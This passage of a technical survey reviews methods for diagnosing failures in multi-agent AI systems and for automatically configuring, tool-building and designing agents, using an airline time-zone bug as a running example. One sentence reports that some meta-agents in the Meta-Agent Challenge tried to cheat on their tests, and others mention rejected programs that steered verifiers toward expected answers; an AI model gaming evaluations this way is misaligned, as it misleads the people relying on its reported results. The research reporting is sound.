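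Finding the step is also easier than identifying the kind of mistake. On Who&When Pro, DeFA identified the failure mode in 41.0% of cases, about half as often as it found the exact step. In the UTC case, perfect attribution would lead an engineer to the search result for flight A or to the agent's use of it, but she would still have to learn from another source that the time was in UTC.

Imperfect diagnoses can still be useful. When Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's explanations into Trace2Skill, a method that turns lessons from past runs into reusable instructions, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the original Trace2Skill.

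### Testing a proposed cause

An explanation of a failure can sound plausible and be wrong, so *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations by building new tasks. For each failure, a language model states what the agent did wrong, when, under what condition (the trigger), and what it should have done. ProbeAgent then builds "sibling" tasks that keep the trigger but change other details, such as the subject, data or file format. If an agent calculated a total from a spreadsheet but never saved the report, a sibling task might require it to query a database and save the result in another format.

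The same agent attempts the siblings, and a model judges whether it makes the same mistake. With at least three siblings, there are three possible verdicts:

- If the mistake recurs in at least two thirds of them, ProbeAgent attributes it to the agent's general behaviour.
- If it never recurs, ProbeAgent calls it task-specific.
- Anything in between counts as weak evidence.

In the UTC case, the agent may have forgotten the five o'clock limit. Siblings that test this explanation would involve other customers with time limits, and correct local times. The agent would probably handle those well, which would count against the explanation. If the proposed trigger were an unlabeled UTC time, the siblings might involve trains or hotel check-ins, and the agent would probably fail again.

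Huang and colleagues ran ProbeAgent on 22 combinations of model and harness, starting with tasks from ten benchmarks, and collected 1,244 failures. In their reported results for sibling testing, 119 of 239 explanations were tested before the budget ran out. Of these, 48 described mistakes that recurred in no sibling, 26 described mistakes that recurred weakly, 20 met the standard for general behaviour, and 25 had too few siblings for a verdict. About a fifth of the explanations with enough siblings therefore described something the agent did regularly. A helper based on a single failed run could easily target a problem that rarely recurs.

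The verdicts are not conclusive. An occasional mistake may not recur in a handful of attempts, even if the explanation is right. A mistake could also recur for a different reason that the siblings share.

Building fair tests was also difficult. ProbeAgent checks that a reference solution passes each new task and that an agent that does nothing fails it. A separate reviewer then rejected 638 candidates that had passed those checks, often because an agent could have gotten credit by taking a shortcut. Each test also needs a program that can tell success from failure, so the airline would have to build a simulated booking system with known departure times before it could use the method.

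### Recognising failures with the same cause

ProbeAgent also groups failures by comparing their written explanations, including the trigger and the suggested correction, and uses a language model to judge the unclear pairs. A chain of similar pairs can link failures that have little in common, so ProbeAgent requires the average similarity within a group to exceed the similarity between any member and any outside failure by a set margin. When Huang and colleagues removed this requirement, 650 of 961 failures ended up in one group.

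The groups are much finer than ordinary categories. In the same set, ProbeAgent divided the 264 failures under the broad heading "incomplete" among 163 groups. For example, some agents planned an action but didn't take it, while others kept researching and never produced the file.

Huang and colleagues tested the descriptions of these groups by showing two people 30 failures, each with its own group's description and a similar one from another group. On average, the two people accepted 90.0% of the correct descriptions and rejected 83.3% of the others. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and nobody tested whether one repair would fix every failure in a group.

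The grouping may also be too fine to be practical. The full set of 1,244 failures produced 565 groups, an average of just over two failures per group, and the largest group had 15. A company that built one helper per group would need hundreds, most of them for problems it had seen once or twice.

The quality of the groups depends on the explanations. "Booked a flight at the wrong time" and "said there were no morning flights" describe different mistakes, so the airline's two complaints would probably end up in separate groups. They would be grouped together only if both explanations mentioned UTC, which would require somebody to know the cause already.

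## Configuring an agent from existing parts

Suppose an engineer has found out that the airline's booking system now returns UTC. The airline still needs something that prevents wrong bookings, and it can get this in three ways:

| Approach | What is new | Example for the UTC case |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Only the choice of agents | Switch on the existing verifier |
| Configuration | Instructions and context, combined with existing tools and models | Create a verifier with instructions to convert every departure time |
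| Synthesis | A component such as new code or a new tool | Write a time converter for the agent to call |

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, reports that early systems with flexible roles mostly selected agents from a pool of candidates. Selection can produce only a fixed number of combinations. A pool of six agents, for example, has 63 non-empty subsets. Configuring an agent has no such limit, because an orchestrator can write any instruction. But a configured agent can learn about the world, or change it, only through existing tools.

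Configuration can be hard to distinguish from synthesis, since some orchestrators write short programs that run several agents in order. Writing such a program is still configuration if it only arranges existing models and tools.

### When a new instruction is enough

The simplest repair for the UTC case is to add a sentence to the agent's prompt explaining that the flight search returns UTC and that the agent should convert each time to local time at the departure airport. A current model can do this arithmetic, and would find that flights A and B leave at 10:15 and 13:40. It might then tell the customer that no flight suits her, because flight C is listed under Saturday, so the prompt also needs an instruction to search the following day.

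The agent would have to get the conversion right in every conversation, including after Los Angeles goes from eight to seven hours behind UTC in spring. Code would be more reliable, but the instruction could work as a stopgap.

An instruction can help even if nobody knows the cause of a failure, as long as an existing tool provides independent information. If the airline's schedule-enquiry agent has a tool that reads the published timetable, an orchestrator could give that tool to a new checker and tell it to compare departure times before each booking.

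Without such a tool, the same instruction is useless because the checker can only reread 18:15 from the booking system. Similarly, Chen and colleagues' router rarely recovered from the harder planted faults when it had no correct result to compare against.

Sometimes even a new tool isn't enough. If the migration converted only some of the records and didn't mark which ones, "18:15" could be either local time or UTC. A converter wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, so somebody would have to check another source, such as the timetable or a log of the migration.

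### AOrchestra

Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AORCHESTRA*, treat configuration as filling in a form with four fields. An agent is a tuple

Φ = (I, C, T, M)

where I is the instruction, C the context, T the set of tools and M the model. The orchestrator can't use the task's tools itself. It has only two actions, delegating a subtask and finishing with an answer, and works like this:

1. It reads the goal and the results so far, and decides on the next subtask.
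2. It fills in the four fields. In the airline's case, the instruction might be to find Friday flights after 17:00, the context might include the customer's route, and the only tool might be the flight search.
3. A new sub-agent works on the subtask for up to 50 steps. It sees only the instruction and context it received, and can call only the tools on its list.
4. The sub-agent returns its result, any files and any error messages. Another model call reviews its work and summarises the main points.
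5. The orchestrator delegates again, up to a limit of ten attempts, or gives its final answer.

Ruan and colleagues tested the system on three benchmarks. GAIA asks questions that require web searches and file handling, Terminal-Bench 2.0 sets tasks on a Linux command line, and SWE-Bench Verified asks for fixes to real software projects. With Gemini-3-Flash as the only model, the success rates on a single attempt, in per cent, were:

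| System | GAIA (165 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (70 tasks) | SWE-Bench Verified (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 49.1 | 28.6 | 64.0 |
| OpenHands | 66.1 | 31.4 | 48.0 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 58.2 | 34.3 | 56.0 |
| Claude Code | not tested | 32.9 | 22.0 |
| AOrchestra | 80.0 | 52.9 | 82.0 |

AOrchestra beat the best alternative by 13.9, 18.6 and 18.0 points. (The paper's text gives the Terminal-Bench gain as 64.29 points, but 52.86 − 34.29 is 18.57.)

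The advantage was less consistent with other models. When DeepSeek-V3.2 ran the sub-agents, AOrchestra's lead on Terminal-Bench shrank to a single task, and mini-SWE-agent did better on SWE-Bench, 84% to 76%. AOrchestra still used Gemini-3-Flash as the orchestrator in those runs, while the other systems used only DeepSeek. These models all date from 2025, and stronger ones may gain less.

AOrchestra is also expensive. With Gemini-3-Flash, it cost an average of $0.79 per GAIA task, compared with $0.07 for ReAct. Some of its advantage could come from doing more work, but probably not all of it. When ReAct was given three attempts at each GAIA task, it succeeded at least once on 66.1% of them, well below AOrchestra's 80.0% on one attempt. On SWE-Bench, however, three attempts with mini-SWE-agent solved 85% of the tasks, slightly more than one attempt with AOrchestra.

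A test on 50 GAIA tasks varied only the context field. The success rate was 96% when the orchestrator selected the relevant context, 86% when sub-agents received no context and 84% when they received everything. The scores that Ruan and colleagues give for each difficulty level produce slightly different averages of 92%, 84% and 84%, in the same order. Selecting the context was best either way, but by only four or five tasks, so this is fairly weak evidence.

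### The missing comparison

Ruan and colleagues argue that roles written in advance will leave gaps, because open environments keep producing new kinds of subtask. This argument is plausible and also applies to FAMA's fixed pool, but Ruan and colleagues' main experiments don't test it. A direct test would compare two versions of a system with the same orchestrator, models, tools and budget. The orchestrator would choose from prewritten roles in one version and write a role for each subtask in the other.

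Claude Code is the closest thing to such a control because it supports predefined sub-agents. But it differs from AOrchestra in many other ways, and on SWE-Bench it scored far below plain ReAct, which has no sub-agents. Its low score therefore can't be attributed to fixed roles.

On Terminal-Bench, a ReAct agent solved 28.6% of the tasks on its own and 48.6% when AOrchestra's orchestrator gave it subtasks. For mini-SWE-agent, the figures were 34.3% and 44.3%. So the orchestration as a whole helped, but it includes splitting up the task, reviewing the results and trying again, all of which a fixed team could also do.

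### How much depends on the orchestrator

How well configuration works depends on the model that fills in the fields. With Gemini-3-Flash running the sub-agents in every case, AOrchestra solved 57.0% of GAIA tasks when Qwen3-8B was the orchestrator and 80.0% when Gemini-3-Flash was. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 2,000 orchestration examples raised its score to 68.5% but nearly doubled the cost per task.

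*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar spread among ten models that created and directed sub-agents on eight kinds of task, without using tools or solving anything themselves. All ten chose from the same sub-agent models, but their average scores ranged from 25.2 for Qwen3-30B-A3B to 50.5 for GPT-5.4. The best sub-agent model scored 24.4 working alone, so the weakest orchestrator added almost nothing. One of the tasks, finding the causes of software failures from logs and other records, is close to what an airline would need here, and even GPT-5.4 scored only 10.0 out of 100 on it.

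*DynaFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the orchestrator more freedom by letting it write a JavaScript program that defines each sub-agent's job, the order in which the sub-agents run and the results that pass between them. The sub-agents are ordinary calls to Qwen3.5-27B, with access to web search. After the program has run, the orchestrator reads the results and can write another program.

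Li and colleagues trained the main agent on 2,257 examples from a stronger model, then on 712 of those that passed a quality check. The check rejected programs that presented unproven claims to sub-agents as facts, steered a verifier towards an expected answer, or failed to pass on necessary information. The sub-agents received no training.

The headline result is 88.1% accuracy on 688 questions, about 11 points ahead of the best baseline. But 200 of these questions come from HotpotQA, where finding the answer usually takes a search, and the baselines had no web search. The scores look quite different without them:

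| Method | All 688 questions | 488 maths and science questions | 200 HotpotQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, answering directly | 71.5% | 81.4% | 47.5% |
| Untrained model, always creating sub-agents | 75.9% | 73.6% | 81.5% |
| Trained model, answering directly | 77.2% | 87.7% | 51.5% |
| Trained model, always creating sub-agents | 88.1% | 90.0% | 83.5% |
| Self-Refine (one untrained model revising its own answers) | 77.2% | 89.1% | 48.0% |
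| AFlow (ready-made workflows) | 76.5% | 88.5% | 47.0% |

On maths and science, creating sub-agents made the untrained model worse. After training, creating them helped, but only by 2.3 points over the trained model's direct answers. AFlow, which used workflows prepared for other benchmarks, scored 1.5 points below DynaFlow, a difference of seven questions out of 488. On HotpotQA, an untrained model with web search and no sub-agents scored 77.5%, so search explains most of DynaFlow's lead there.

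The study's strongest evidence is that training raised performance from 73.6% to 90.0% when the main agent always had to create sub-agents. The sub-agents were the same before and after training, so the improvement came from how the main agent instructed them and used their answers. Before training, the main agent usually wrote programs with a single sub-agent or several unconnected ones. Only 12.6% of its programs passed earlier results to later sub-agents and included instructions for using them, compared with 97.7% after training.

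### Kimi K2.5's sub-agents

Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model to create sub-agents that work in parallel. The sub-agents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and only the orchestrator learns (Kimi Team, *Kimi K2.5*, 2026). If both learned at once, it would be hard to tell which deserved credit for a good answer.

The orchestrator learns by reinforcement, with the reward

r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

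The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, since it otherwise tends to fall back on working alone. The second rewards subtasks that sub-agents complete, because an orchestrator could otherwise collect the first reward by creating many agents with nothing useful to do. The last term measures success on the task. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink to zero during training, leaving only the reward for task success.

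The training also limits "critical steps", which are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent, added up over all stages. If three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 40 steps in parallel, they add 40 to the total. Adding a fourth that takes 30 steps doesn't increase the total, but splitting up the 40-step job saves time.

With sub-agents, Kimi K2.5's score rose from 60.6% to 78.4% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web research, and from 72.7% to 79.0% on WideSearch, which requires collecting many facts. On WideSearch, it also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster with sub-agents than without them.

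These comparisons are with a single agent, so they provide no evidence about fixed roles. Much of the BrowseComp gain may also come from keeping each agent's context short. A single agent that discarded its history whenever the history grew too long scored 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the version with sub-agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) reports that Moonshot has since raised the maximum number of sub-agents from 100 in K2.5 to 300 in K2.6, and rates the details of K2.5's training as not reproducible from the public report.

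### Reusable designs compared with new ones

The nearest thing to a test of reuse against creation comes from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?*. They compared AFlow, which searches for workflows that suit a whole dataset, with ScoreFlow, which writes a new workflow for every question. The scores below are percentages of questions:

| Dataset | Best reusable workflow | New workflow per question | At least one of five reusable workflows correct | Best reusable workflow correct at least once in five runs |
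|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 90.3 | 91.5 | 93.9 | 92.5 |
| HumanEval (code) | 99.2 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 96.6 | 97.8 | 97.4 | 96.9 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 82.9 | 84.4 | 87.0 | 83.4 |

Writing a new workflow for each question scored 1.2 to 1.4 points higher than the best reusable workflow on three datasets and slightly lower on the fourth. A pool of five reusable workflows covered more questions than ScoreFlow answered on three of the four, but that comparison favors the pool because it assumes a perfect selector and gives the pool five attempts to ScoreFlow's one. On DROP, running the same workflow five times achieved more than half of the pool's gain. On MATH, repetition helped very little, so the variety of workflows mattered there.

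These results weaken the case for creating new agents for each request, at least on familiar types of question. They are less informative about the open environments that Ruan and colleagues had in mind. The datasets contain self-contained questions, with no customers or changing databases, and a single workflow already answers most of them.

One option between using fixed agents and creating new ones is to adapt prewritten roles. In *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026), a planning model picks profiles from a catalogue and rewrites them for the task. On 117 crafting problems in a Minecraft simulator, AutoSwarm succeeded on 74.4%, compared with 60.7% for OpenAI's Codex working alone and 59.0% for Codex with its built-in sub-agents. AutoSwarm's score fell to 61.5% without the review of each agent's work, and to 70.1% without the written requirements for each agent's output. Most of the gain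 therefore seems to depend on reviewing the work. Neither test used the profiles without rewriting them, so the value of rewriting is unknown.

Creating more agents doesn't reliably help either. In *When to Use Subagents* (2026), a system using DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to score lower on two benchmarks and use more text when it could create more agents, or when its sub-agents could create their own.

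### Finding a gap in the pool

AOrchestra, DynaFlow and Kimi K2.5 routinely create sub-agents. A system could instead keep a pool of agents and add to it only when something is missing. In *OptAgent*, Jiang, Xu and Dong (2026) built this function into a system that simulates and manages building energy use.

OptAgent has 11 specialists and 72 tools. Each specialist has an "agent card", a short file that lists its role, its model, the tools it may call, some example tasks and any constraints. An optional check compares each request with these cards and finds a gap if no agent has a necessary tool or covers the subject. The orchestrator then fills the gap by writing a card for a new specialist with a suitable subset of the tools, or by adding tools to an existing card. Adding tools to an agent also increases the damage it could do. Jiang and colleagues compare this process to a human resources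 department.

They ran almost 4,000 tests of the system but report no separate result for this function. Each test case lists in advance the agents and tools a correct run should use, so the benchmark mainly measures how well the orchestrator works with a known pool.

The tests do support giving a model only the information it needs. When the orchestrator received full descriptions of all the tools, the system scored 0.22 out of 1 for choosing the right ones. The score was 0.69 when the orchestrator first chose from a list of names and then received full descriptions of only the tools it had chosen. Most of the models were small enough to run on local machines, and stronger models may cope better with long lists.

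OptAgent's check can find a job that no agent has or a tool that no agent may use, but it would not find the airline's problem, which is that an agent is working from wrong departure times. The customer wants to change a flight, an agent has that job, and that agent may use every tool the job normally requires. If the airline discovered the problem another way, the orchestrator could write a card for a timetable checker, but the new agent would help only if an existing tool could read the timetable.

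## Creating a component that does not yet exist

If the airline has no tool that reads the timetable or converts times, a self-repairing system must write one. Current models could write a time converter in seconds. The harder parts are working out what the new code should compute, deciding when the agent should use it, and checking that it fixes more bookings than it breaks.

*TimeEvo* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is designed to do all of this. It answers multiple-choice questions about time series, which are sequences of measurements such as hourly temperatures. In one task, it must decide whether a short series is normal or contains an anomaly. Every question has a known answer. The underlying model never changes, and TimeEvo improves the agent by building a library of tools.

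### Expert tools and self-revision

Yang and colleagues first tried two easier remedies on ten tasks, with three models (GPT-5.6-luna, GPT-5.6-terra and GPT-5.4-mini).

The agent received 21 expert-written tools for analyzing time series. Accuracy rose by 9.5 to 13.5 points on one forecasting task but fell by 5.8 to 8.8 points on the anomaly task, even though one of the tools was an anomaly detector. All three models got worse on the anomaly task, so the problem was probably not specific to one model.

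They also had the agent criticise and revise its own answers once. With GPT-5.6-luna, this changed 147 of about 2,200 answers. It corrected 49, made 56 correct answers wrong, and replaced 42 wrong answers with different wrong ones. The average score moved by less than a point, so it did not reveal the 56 new errors. On one task, the revision changed 14 answers, corrected none and made 11 correct answers wrong.

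### From failures to new tools

TimeEvo starts with an empty library and works as follows:

1. The agent answers a set of training questions, and the system collects the ones it gets wrong. It separates errors where the agent used a tool from errors where it didn't, because a faulty tool and a missing tool need different repairs.
2. A model reads a sample of the errors, defines up to eight categories and assigns every error to one. It doesn't see which type of question each error came from, so it has to group errors by what the agent was unable to do.
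3. For each group, a planning model writes a "measurement contract". This names the cause of the errors, the quantity the agent needs, the inputs required to calculate it, a criterion for success, and the kinds of question where the tool should and shouldn't run. A second planner merges contracts that ask for the same thing.
4. A model has up to three attempts to write the tool, which is normally a short Python function. The tool returns numbers and never an answer, and it returns nothing if its inputs are missing.
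5. The system tries the tool on up to 32 errors from the same group that it had held back. The tool must fix at least one of them, and the record must show that it actually ran.
6. The old and new libraries answer the same validation questions, and the system compares the results.

The contract also specifies one of four actions, since a new tool isn't always the right repair:

| Action | When the planner chooses it | Example for the UTC case |
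|---|---|---|
| Create | The agent lacks some evidence | Write a function that converts UTC to local time |
| Refine | The agent ignores or misreads a tool's result | Tell the agent to compare the converted time with the customer's limit |
| Rescope | A tool runs on the wrong questions | Keep the converter away from bookings that already show local time |
| Retire | A tool should leave the library | Remove the converter if the engineers switch back to local time |

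If the airline's staff looked up the real departure times for a few hundred flight searches, the planner could see that the booking system returned 18:15 for a flight that left at 10:15, along with similar mismatches at airports in other time zones. The planner could then write a contract for "local departure time at the airport" that applies to search results but not to the tool that fetches existing bookings, if that tool still returns local time.

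In TimeEvo, the agent first answers a question as it did before. If the question falls within a new tool's scope, the agent then looks at the tool's numbers and decides whether to keep its answer. Yang and colleagues compared this review with automatically replacing the old answer, in four combinations of task and model. The review turned 3 to 22 correct answers into wrong ones, and automatic replacement did so to 26 to 59. But automatic replacement also fixed more wrong answers, so the net results were similar in three of the four combinations.

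### The acceptance rule

Let h be the number of answers that the new library fixes, m the number it breaks, and n the number of validation questions. Then

gain = (h − m) / n

lower bound = gain − 1.96 × √(h + m) / n

The library passes if the lower bound is above zero. Only changed answers provide evidence about which library is better. If each change were equally likely to help or harm, the difference h − m would have a standard deviation of √(h + m) and would fall within 1.96 standard deviations of zero about 95% of the time. If no answers change, the formula uses 1 in place of h + m.

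Suppose a new library fixes 18 of 200 answers and breaks 6. The gain is 6 points and the margin is 1.96 × √24 / 200, or 4.8 points. The lower bound is about 1.2 points, so the library passes. A library that fixes 3 answers and breaks none has a gain of 1.5 points but a margin of 1.7, so it fails.

A library passes this test whenever h − m is greater than 1.96 × √(h + m), where h is the number of fixes and m is the number of breakages. The number of questions cancels out, so four fixes with no breakages are enough whether the test has 50 questions or 5,000. A longer test is still useful because it usually reveals more fixes and breakages.

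The main experiments also used a looser rule, because they ran for only one round and could not gather more evidence later. Under this rule, a library can pass if it fixes at least three more answers than it breaks and breaks no more than 10% of all answers. With more than 150 questions, the required net gain rises to 2% of the questions. With 400 questions, a library that fixed 48 answers and broke 40 would therefore pass. That may be acceptable on a benchmark, but an airline would be unwise to accept 40 new mistakes for a net gain of eight correct answers.

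TimeEvo tests the whole library at once because tools that work well separately can interfere with each other. If a library fails, the system removes the tools that did clear harm and retests only once, because repeated retesting would gradually fit the library to the validation questions. Across 30 runs, 22 libraries passed directly, seven passed after pruning and one failed. The models tried 483 times to write a component, and 113 components ended up in use, nearly all of them tools.

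Yang and colleagues report that removing the acceptance test hurt accuracy. In one pair of anomaly runs, the agent finished 1.25 points below its starting accuracy without the test and 16.25 points above it with the test. But the two runs had also produced different tool libraries. The test would have prevented the 1.25-point loss by rejecting the bad library, but it couldn't have improved that library. In another run without the test, accuracy rose 3.25 points with a library that would have failed both rules. The acceptance test is therefore better understood as a safeguard than as the source of TimeEvo's gains.

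### How much the new tools helped

With GPT-5.6-luna, the new tools raised average accuracy from 56.0% to 64.8%, and gains on individual tasks ranged from 1.5 to 14.7 points. All 30 combinations of task and model improved, by 0.8 to 16.9 points. But results varied between runs, and a separate run with the same model gained 26.3 points on a classification task, compared with 12.1 in the main results.

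TimeEvo was the best method on only five of luna's ten tasks. A ready-made forecasting model did better on two forecasting tasks, and putting four solved examples in the prompt did better on two others. But each alternative made luna worse on at least two tasks, and TimeEvo made it worse on none.

In one repair, the new tool supplied a calculation that the agent had not done. The question asked which of several lists of numbers was the Fourier transform of a series (its breakdown into frequencies). The agent had picked the list that looked most like a typical spectrum. After the tool calculated the transform, the agent switched to the option that matched.

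Stronger models had the same weakness. Without tools, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-sol averaged 55.6% to 57.1%, about the same as luna. When Yang and colleagues gave them the library luna had produced, their averages rose by 8.3 to 10.7 points. Only one of the 30 results was negative. This is good evidence that a cheap model can build tools for an expensive one, and that upgrading the model doesn't always fill a gap in the tools.

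The TimeEvo result is weaker evidence that the agent needed a specialised library. The agent had no general tool for running its own code in any of the comparisons, though many current agents have one. With such a tool, it might have calculated the Fourier transform without TimeEvo.

### Why known answers matter

TimeEvo uses known answers to find failures, try out tools and decide whether to accept them. Some tools also set thresholds with a small decision tree that the system fits to the training answers. When Yang and colleagues removed these trees, both anomaly runs produced libraries that failed the acceptance test. Much of the gain on anomalies therefore probably comes from learning what the benchmark counts as an anomaly. This is a legitimate use of training data, but it requires several hundred correctly labeled examples.

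A company that reviews its agent's work may already have a substitute for an answer key. *SkillForge* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) used 1,883 customer-support tickets from a large cloud provider, to which human engineers had replied. The system compares the agent's reply with the engineer's and sorts the failures into problems of knowledge, tool use, clarifying questions and style. It then rewrites a "skill", a set of instructions and reference documents that the agent reads before handling a ticket. Liu and colleagues don't let the system write new scripts, which they consider a risk to security and stability, so it is closer to configuration than to TimeEvo.

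After three rounds of revision, the share of replies consistent with the engineers' rose by 9 to 12 points on later tickets that the system had not used. Even skills that experts wrote by hand improved by 11 points. A language model judged consistency and agreed with human experts on more than 90% of a sample.

Tool-use and style failures kept falling each round, but knowledge failures stopped falling after the first. Liu and colleagues think this is partly because engineers contradict one another and leave out their reasoning. The system also deliberately keeps facts about individual cases out of the skill, which limits how many gaps it can fill.

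If the airline's staff used the same booking system, they would make the same mistake as the agent, so their replies would be a poor answer key for the UTC problem.

### Designing whole agents

TimeEvo adds tools to an agent whose basic design stays the same. A meta-agent, which designs or improves other agents, can instead write the whole program. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, or ADAS (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), introduced a simple version of this approach. The meta-agent writes an agent as code, tests it on training questions, and adds the code and its score to an archive, which it reads before writing the next agent.

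The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), from an overlapping group of researchers, applied a similar idea to coding agents that modify their own code. Its name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would improve it. The newer system relies on tests instead of proofs to evaluate changes.

Keeping an archive doesn't guarantee that a meta-agent learns from it. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) compared three versions of the ADAS search on four datasets. Average test scores were 52.2% when the meta-agent saw every earlier design, 55.9% when it saw only the seven standard designs it had started with, and 55.2% when it saw the seven best designs so far. The best starting design scored 49.0%. Showing the meta-agent the whole archive was therefore worse than showing it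 nothing the search had found. But the meta-agent was GPT-4o and the agents ran on GPT-3.5, so these results are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Newer coding agents can search a large archive and read only the parts they need. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, a folder with the code, scores and full trajectories of every earlier harness. In a typical run, the agent wrote and tested about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

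Access to the trajectories made a large difference in text classification, where the harness decides which labelled examples a model sees. The median harness scored 50.0% when Claude Code could read the trajectories, 34.9% when it received only scores and summaries, and 34.6% with scores alone. In the final test, the best harness scored 48.6%, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed one, and added less than a quarter as much text to the model's input. It also had the highest average on nine datasets not used in the search, 73.1% against 70.2%.

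The result on Terminal-Bench 2.0 is less convincing. Lee and colleagues' search started from two strong public harnesses and produced a new harness that solved 76.4% of the tasks with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for the better of the original two. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the difference is one or two tasks. They also used the same tasks for the search and the final score, although they checked the new harness for text copied from the tasks.

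*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter model to edit its own harness as well as solve the tasks, which removes the need for a separate, stronger designer. The paper reports results comparable to those of Meta-Harness on text classification.

### The Meta-Agent Challenge

*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models design agents with little guidance. Each model, acting as a meta-agent, had 12 or 24 hours to write an agent. It could test its work on a development set but never saw the final test questions. The finished agent then ran on a weaker model, either Qwen3-8B (for mathematics, science and programming questions) or Claude Haiku 4.5 (for software repairs and command-line tasks).

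Lu and colleagues ran each of 39 combinations of model and domain three times. Only five had an average above the human baseline:

| Domain | Meta-agent's model | Designed agent | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.3% | 73.3% |
| Mathematics | Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| Programming | Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| Command line | Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 32.6% |
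| Command line | DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 34.5% | 32.6% |

Most of these leads are small, and some baselines are harder to beat than others. For software repairs and command-line tasks, the designed agents had to beat the better of two established harnesses. In the other three domains, the human baseline appears to be a minimal agent that nobody had optimised. The meta-agents still fell short of that baseline in 18 of 21 combinations, after up to 12 hours of work.

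Results also varied widely between runs. In a third of the combinations, the standard deviation was more than 10 percentage points, compared with at most 5.3 for the human baselines. Claude Sonnet 4.6 designed science agents that scored 56.5%, 58.5% and 0%. Some agents in the challenge scored zero because they hadn't saved partial answers when time ran out. This variation matters less if a company can generate several designs, test them and keep the best before using one.

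The best designs were simple. For the question-answering domains, they sampled several answers from the model in parallel, took a majority vote, and ran code where that helped. None of the best question-answering agents used elaborate planning or a team of specialised workers. For software repairs and command-line tasks, the best designs used an ordinary tool loop with a few tools and one reminder to check the work before finishing. The best software-repair agent also searched the code for names in the bug report before its first model call, and rejected edits to test files.

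Successful meta-agents tended to work longer overall and to leave more time between tests. The number of tests they ran had little to do with the result. Some meta-agents tried to cheat, but the benchmark's safeguards prevented this from raising their test scores.

### Later models and stronger starting points

Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, tested later models on a related job, improving an existing harness within a fixed testing budget. They ran five models as optimisers, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi K3. Performance is measured by the share of the possible improvement that the optimiser achieves:

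normalised gain = (new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

An improvement from 40% to 70%, for example, has a normalised gain of 0.5. Claude Opus 5 ranked highest overall. Converting its average gains with one coding tool, OpenCode, back into ordinary scores gives these approximate results:

| Task | Starting harness | After Opus 5's changes | Best of five ready-made harnesses |
|---|---|---|---|
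| Questions about office documents | 34% | 76% | 73% |
| Research in a fixed collection | 46% | 76% | 70% |
| Command-line tasks | 24% | 45% | 61% |
| General assistant questions | 0% | 41% | 51% |

Opus 5 beat the ready-made harnesses on two tasks and did much worse than them on the other two. The comparison somewhat favours Opus 5 because it could adapt its harness to each task, while the ready-made ones ran unchanged.

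Automated design is improving. Ursekar and colleagues also tested successive Claude and GPT releases from November 2025 to July 2026, and the last release beat the first in all six comparisons. But the gains were much smaller when the starting harness was already good. On the general assistant questions, the average normalised gain across all optimisers was 0.31 from a stub that did nothing, 0.16 from a harness that scored 47.5%, and 0.02 from one that scored 59.6%. The pattern was the same on the command-line tasks. A company with a good harness is therefore unlikely to gain much by asking a model to improve it in general. A repair for one specific failure may still help, but this experiment didn't test that.

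On the three tasks that started from a working harness, every improved harness lost part of its gain when a different model ran it. In 115 of 162 runs, the final test score was also lower than the best validation score during the search.

Ursekar and colleagues' results also complicate the evidence from Meta-Harness about reading trajectories. Their optimisers requested full trajectories in only seven of 180 runs, and those that spent more of their actions reading test output tended to gain less. This is only a correlation, whereas Lee and colleagues deliberately varied what the designer could read. Ursekar and colleagues' optimisers also had summaries of every development case, which may have been enough to locate the problem. A list of failed bookings would probably not be enough for a failure like the switch to UTC, because the important clue is the time the booking system returned.

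### Diversity and coverage

A new agent adds coverage only if it repairs failures that the rest of the pool can't. El and colleagues therefore checked whether the agents in their searches got the same questions right. The agents often behaved alike, especially when each new design started from the best earlier ones. The main measure makes accurate agents look more similar than inaccurate ones, but a second measure showed the same trends.

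El and colleagues' coverage figures seem to suggest otherwise, but it is unclear how much the extra agents added. The 90 agents from each type of search together answered an average of 94% to 96% of the training questions correctly at least once, while the best single agents averaged 55% to 60%. However, two of the four datasets offer four choices per question, and 90 random guesses would almost certainly include the right one. Coverage of 89% to 95% is more impressive on the mathematics dataset, where agents have to produce a number, but some of it could still come from lucky runs. El and colleagues don't compare it with 90 runs of a single agent.

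### When a new design pays for itself

Designing an agent has a one-off cost, and El and colleagues calculated how many questions the agent must answer before this cost is worth paying. Let C be the cost of the design, c₁ and a₁ the new agent's cost per question and accuracy, and c₀ and a₀ the same figures for the existing agent. The new agent has the lower cost per correct answer once the number of questions n satisfies

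n > C / (c₀ × a₁ / a₀ − c₁)

If the term in brackets is zero or negative, the design never pays for itself.

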